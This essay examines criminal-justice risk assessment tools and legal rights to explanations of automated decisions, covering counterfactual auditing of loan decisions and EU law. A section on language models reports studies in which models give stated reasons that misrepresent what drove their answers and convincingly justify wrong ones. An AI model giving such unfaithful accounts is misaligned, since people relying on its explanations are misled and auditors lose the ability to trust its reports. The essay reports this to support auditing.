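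Officials cannot answer any of the four questions without access to the algorithm and validation data. The report criticizes Wisconsin for signing a nondisclosure agreement with a developer, and tells states to use their purchasing power to demand openness, as the 2017 letter told Massachusetts to do. But the authors call transparency necessary but not sufficient. Pennsylvania's relatively open process did not persuade the tool's critics, and publishing Kentucky's algorithm would not have made judges in different counties respond to it the same way. The authors also want the agencies that buy and use the tools to be open, including with data on what happens afterwards.

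### What the tools change in practice

Much of the newer evidence supports the report's emphasis on judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk assessment tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. In the Wisconsin trial of 1,891 cases, judges who received the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Their rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly from those of judges without it, and this held across race and gender.

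A larger trial in four Utah counties found a bigger effect on judges' decisions. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed 9,855 cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the same tool's output. Judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see the output and 24% when they did. Utah judges made these decisions from paper files, with no hearing, which may have given the tool more influence. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the tool's development, partly funded the study.

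The Utah figures also resemble those from Santa Cruz. When judges saw the tool's output, they followed about 84% of its recommendations against release without bail, but only about 28% of its recommendations for such release. The tool made judges more lenient on average, but they still set bail for most of the people it recommended releasing without bail. These figures cover only what judges ordered, and some defendants stayed in jail for other reasons.

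A risk score does not show whether bail would change what a defendant does. Imai and colleagues raise this problem, which Bavitz had noticed in *Brangan*, but the four questions mostly do not cover it. A government could buy an accurate tool that everyone understands and still not know whom it makes sense to detain.

The evidence on racial gaps is more mixed. The most favorable evidence comes from *Racial Disparity in Federal Pretrial Detention Recommendations*, a study of more than 650,000 federal cases. It found that the racial gap in recommendations to detain fell by 75% between 2004 and 2024, with a lasting drop after full adoption of a risk assessment tool in 2011. But the study did not assign the tool at random, so other changes could have contributed. It also measured recommendations, which judges can reject.

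*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) cites research showing that judges in Virginia used a sentencing tool at first but relied on it less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when these judges departed from the tool's advice, they tended to give black defendants longer sentences. According to Shang, a 2025 study in New York City similarly found that judges did not follow a tool's recommendations and were not consistent across races. These findings weaken the 2018 report's worry that judges would defer too readily to a computer's number, but strengthen its lesson from Kentucky that a tool with no bias of its own may leave racial gaps in place if judges can choose when to follow it.

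The report's recommendations to states cover this. Like the 2017 letter, they include training and clear rules for acting on scores, and they add contracts flexible enough to allow later changes. But the report's four questions for purchasing officials are mainly about the tool, and an official who answered only those could miss what has mattered most in practice.

### Who checks the answers?

The authors describe their four questions as a starting point, and do not say how low an accuracy score should rule a tool out or who should check an agency's answers. They compare the questions with several kinds of impact assessment, including one that European Union law requires before some uses of personal data. They admire that requirement as a firm regulatory commitment, but their own questions are not binding, so an agency could answer all four badly and still buy the tool.

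Wisconsin had no outside check until a prisoner appealed. A legislature could do better by withholding money until an independent body reviews the answers, or by requiring contracts that let the state cancel if local validation fails. Either approach would require someone with the expertise to judge the evidence and the authority to stop the purchase. The report does not specify who that should be.

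## When should an AI system have to explain its decisions?

A defendant needs to know what went into a risk score to contest it, but a law that requires explanations also has to define what an adequate one contains. Bavitz worked on this in a Berkman Klein Center working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, which met more than a dozen times. Its paper's lead authors were Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz.

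Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, define an explanation as an account, in terms a person can understand, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. A general description of how the system works does not count. The account should show how far a given input influenced or determined the result, which means answering at least one of these questions:

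- What were the main factors in the decision? People may want to confirm that a custody ruling considered the child's interests, or that a prosecution ignored race.
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? This helps when a factor has both proper and improper uses.
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one? A bank may rely on income, but applicants would lose trust in a bank that gave it more weight in one case than in another just like it.

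### When people owe each other reasons

Explanations take time, so society does not demand them for every decision. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. For this reason, only new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues.

The working group found three conditions that usually hold when someone owes an explanation. Two of them are that the decision affects somebody else and that there is some value in knowing about an error, usually because someone could compensate the victim or decide better next time. An investor who loses a client's money may owe an explanation, but one who loses their own money does not. A casino would gain nothing by asking a gambler why he bet on the winning number.

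There must also be a reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look inadequate, as when a lender never checked an applicant's credit report. The result may make no sense, as when a self-driving car veers off an empty road. Or the decision-maker may have a motive to cheat, as company directors sometimes do. These conditions trade off, so a serious injury can justify demanding an explanation on weaker evidence of a mistake.

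US civil law roughly follows this pattern. A plaintiff has to show an injury that a court can remedy and offer some evidence of wrongdoing before the defendant must answer. Beyond that, the rules vary widely. Under strict liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design, so an explanation is irrelevant. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons so that the defendant can find and challenge mistakes. A jury need not explain its verdict, partly because public accountability might push jurors towards popular but legally wrong decisions. The working group attributed some of this variation to historical accident.

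Requiring a reason to suspect an error is awkward for automated decisions, because people who do not know that a system scored them have little reason to suspect one. In *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on government AI, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call notice an essential prerequisite for challenging a decision. They want agencies to tell the public before adopting a system, and to tell each person whose case it helped to decide.

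### Testing one loan decision

The working group's main technical claim was that AI systems can usually give the kind of explanation the law requires of people. This doesn't involve tracing every calculation inside the system, just as a judge can explain a decision without describing the signals between neurons.

Suppose a lender's AI system refuses a loan to someone who earns $40,000 and has missed two payments. The lender can rerun the application with small changes to income, payment history and other details, and see which changes affect the result most. Those are the main factors for this applicant, though another person's refusal might depend on something else. The lender can then test whether a single factor was decisive by changing only that factor. For example, if the system approves the application with an income of $46,000, income was decisive.

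A separate explanation system turns these results into a rule that a person can read, such as "refuse this applicant if income is below $45,000". The rule is an accurate explanation only if it predicts what the lender's system would do in similar cases. Let f(x) be the AI system's decision on application x, and e(x) the decision the rule predicts. The explanation is faithful around this applicant if e(x′) = f(x′) for every application x′ that differs only slightly from x.

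An auditor might get these results:

| Change to the application | Rule predicts | AI system decides |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income of $44,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income of $46,000 | Approve | Approve |
| One missed payment instead of two | Refuse | Refuse |
| Different race | Refuse | Approve |

In the last row, the rule fails to predict the system's decision. The rule left out a factor that mattered, and the applicant now has evidence that race affected the refusal. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a court would need no more than this. The lender may want to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm caused the problem, but the legal question does not depend on the answer.

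A regulator could also measure how often the two columns agree, and require faithful explanations in a set share of cases or certain kinds of cases. That would let a company use more complex logic for the few decisions that need it. The rule does not have to hold for very different applicants, just as an explanation of how doctors treated a frail, elderly patient need not apply to a young one with cancer. The working group did not specify how similar two cases must be, so a regulator would have to decide that.

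Because the test uses only inputs and outputs, the lender can keep the system's inner workings secret. A court could likewise have found out whether Eric Loomis's gender affected his COMPAS score by rerunning the tool with only that answer changed, without seeing the company's method. But the company would have to allow the test, and the trade secret claims that Bavitz later warned Massachusetts lawmakers about might hinder that too.

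### Where the test fails

The loan example is easy because income and missed payments are already concepts that people use. Many systems take in much less readable data, such as the pixels of an image or tens of thousands of variables from a patient's records. A doctor would sum up some of those variables as "sepsis", but an AI system needs training on labeled examples before anyone can question it in such terms. It is also harder to change only one factor. To test whether a face recognition system treats women differently, an auditor needs a second face that matches the original in every way except gender.

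If a regulator names the relevant concepts in advance, developers can train their systems to use them. In lawsuits, the parties often discover which concepts matter only after the harm has occurred. A person can answer a new question about a past decision, but an AI system may need new training data to do so. If a lender never recorded its applicants' ages, nobody can work out which of its other data stood in for age. Courts already have ways to deal with missing records, such as assuming that the records would have hurt the case of the party that should have kept them. The two sides could also agree on a substitute measure.

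Proxy variables cause a more basic problem. An AI system that isn't given someone's race can still reconstruct it, or something close to it, from other data. Shopping habits alone can reveal age, gender and social class. People often assume that a decision-maker who did not know someone's race could not have used it, but that assumption fails here. In the loan example, the system might not have race among its inputs. Changing only the applicant's race would then have no effect, even if the system penalized a pattern of purchases that was more common in one racial group.

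To detect this, a company has to collect the information it must not use in its decisions. The working group wanted the law to permit that, but only for testing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a July 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act now lets the providers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. The amendment does not require them to look for such bias.

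### Why hold AI to the human standard?

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended that, for now, an AI system should be able to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to do so. Otherwise, people could use software to avoid legal accountability for their decisions. Under this rule, a risk assessment tool that influences bail in Massachusetts would have to be explainable, since *Brangan* requires judges to give reasons for unaffordable bail.

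The working group had several reasons for not asking for more. Building an explanation system takes engineering work, which is a heavier burden for small companies. A strict rule might also lead companies to choose a worse system because it is easier to explain. A toaster maker, for example, might drop a smart feature rather than build a way to explain how the toaster determined that the bread was ready. But for loans, the group thought it could be worth accepting slightly less accuracy to check for discrimination. In criminal justice, the reviews discussed earlier suggest that the loss of accuracy is small.

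The group's comparison of people and machines also supports asking more of AI. People can explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, but they often misremember their reasons or adjust them to please others. An AI system can store its inputs and outputs exactly and is not subject to social pressure, so it does not need the protection that the law gives juries. Its developers have to plan for explanations from the start, but after that, each explanation should cost little. The working group left open whether people and machines should eventually face different standards. It wanted the role of explanation reconsidered from time to time because there was little data on what explanations would cost.

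Explanation is also just one way to hold a system accountable. Statistical evidence can show that an aircraft landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, or that a lender approves more men than women with similar finances. Some discrimination shows up only in statistics across many cases, as the dispute over COMPAS's false positive rates illustrates, but those statistics cannot establish what went wrong in one person's case. A mathematical proof can guarantee that an encryption or vote-counting system follows its rules, if someone can state those rules completely. The group thought explanation was most useful where people cannot fully specify the goal in advance and the inputs may contain mistakes, both of which are true of bail decisions.

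### Can explanations mislead?

Some critics think explanations can do more harm than good. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, argue that the law requires reasons to improve decisions, help people challenge them, respect the people involved and strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Much of this depends on human psychology. A judge who has to write reasons slows down and thinks about colleagues and appeals, but a prediction algorithm does not. The critics also doubt that explanations help people challenge decisions, because few laypeople can read the charts that current methods produce, and a lender has little incentive to help an applicant overturn a refusal.

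They conclude that machine explanations serve only the last of these purposes well, making a decision seem legitimate whether or not it is. They cite research in which people complied more readily with a computer's request when it came with an empty justification.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explanations can shift blame. If a system gives reasons, people may see it as the decision-maker and forget about its designers. Telling our applicant that an extra $6,000 of income would have secured the loan may also make the refusal look like the applicant's own fault, although the applicant did not set the threshold and may be unable to earn more. A company could encourage either impression. The evidence that explanations shift blame is indirect, since the experiments cited in the paper found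 that people blame algorithms for harm whether or not the algorithms are explainable. Lima and colleagues still consider explainable systems necessary, but prefer models that people can understand from the outset to explanations added afterwards.

The best reply is that the critics are mainly concerned with what a company tells the person it has judged, while the working group wanted explanations that someone could test. An empty justification would fail the test because it would not predict how the system treats slightly different applications. A lender that expects such tests also has a reason to build its system carefully, even though the software itself feels no pressure. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might affect designers this way, but expect the effect to be small. A court can also hold the lender responsible for the refusal, whatever reason the system gives.

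This reply works only if someone with access runs the tests, which an applicant usually cannot do. Even a faithful explanation can be selective. If either a higher income or a better payment record would have secured the loan, the lender could truthfully mention only the less embarrassing one. Landau and colleagues therefore treat explanation as necessary but not sufficient. They also want agencies to keep the records needed to reproduce a decision, and say that people challenging a system may sometimes need experts to examine its code and data.

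### Language models and their stated reasons

The working group wrote before chatbots could produce fluent reasons for almost anything. Its claim that explanation is feasible holds up best for systems that score people on a fixed list of facts, as most risk assessment tools do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a harder case because the same model can produce both the decision and the explanation. The 2017 design kept the two separate so that one could be used to check the other.

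A model's stated reasons can be false. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and others, which found that language models can write step-by-step reasoning that systematically misrepresents what drove their answers. They also cite work showing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from the same year, could explain wrong answers convincingly. Today's models are much more capable, so these results do not show how often the problem occurs now. But a more capable model could also write a more persuasive false explanation, so a lender cannot treat fluency as evidence that an explanation is accurate.

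An auditor can still use the 2017 test to check. If a language model refuses a loan and gives low income as the reason, the auditor can raise the income and run the application again. If the model still refuses, income was not decisive. If the answer changes when the auditor changes only the applicant's name, something missing from the explanation affected the decision. The auditor would have to repeat each version many times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. This inconsistency is also a legal problem, because Landau and colleagues say that a government system must give the same output for the same inputs when someone challenges a decision.

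### Legal rights to an explanation

In the United States, due process gives people some right to understand a government decision against them. Landau and colleagues cite a 1985 federal ruling that a written notice must be in terms the claimant can understand. But due process restricts the government, so it would not help our applicant against a private lender.

The European Union has gone further. In 2017 the working group thought that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required explanations only in very limited contexts. A case about a mobile phone contract has since given that requirement more force. An Austrian operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved, and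 another asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to the working group's second question. A company that claims the information includes trade secrets must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access in every case that involves a trade secret.

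The AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with the help of AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organization that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include law enforcement, the administration of justice and access to essential services. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The article does not mention counterfactuals, so an organization might satisfy it by listing the main factors without saying what would have changed the outcome.

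It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act has applied generally since August 2, 2026, but the July amendment, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, postpones the rules that define these high-risk systems until December 2, 2027. The amendment does not specify whether Article 86 can apply before those rules do. High-risk systems already on the market or in use by December 2, 2027 fall outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but the makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.
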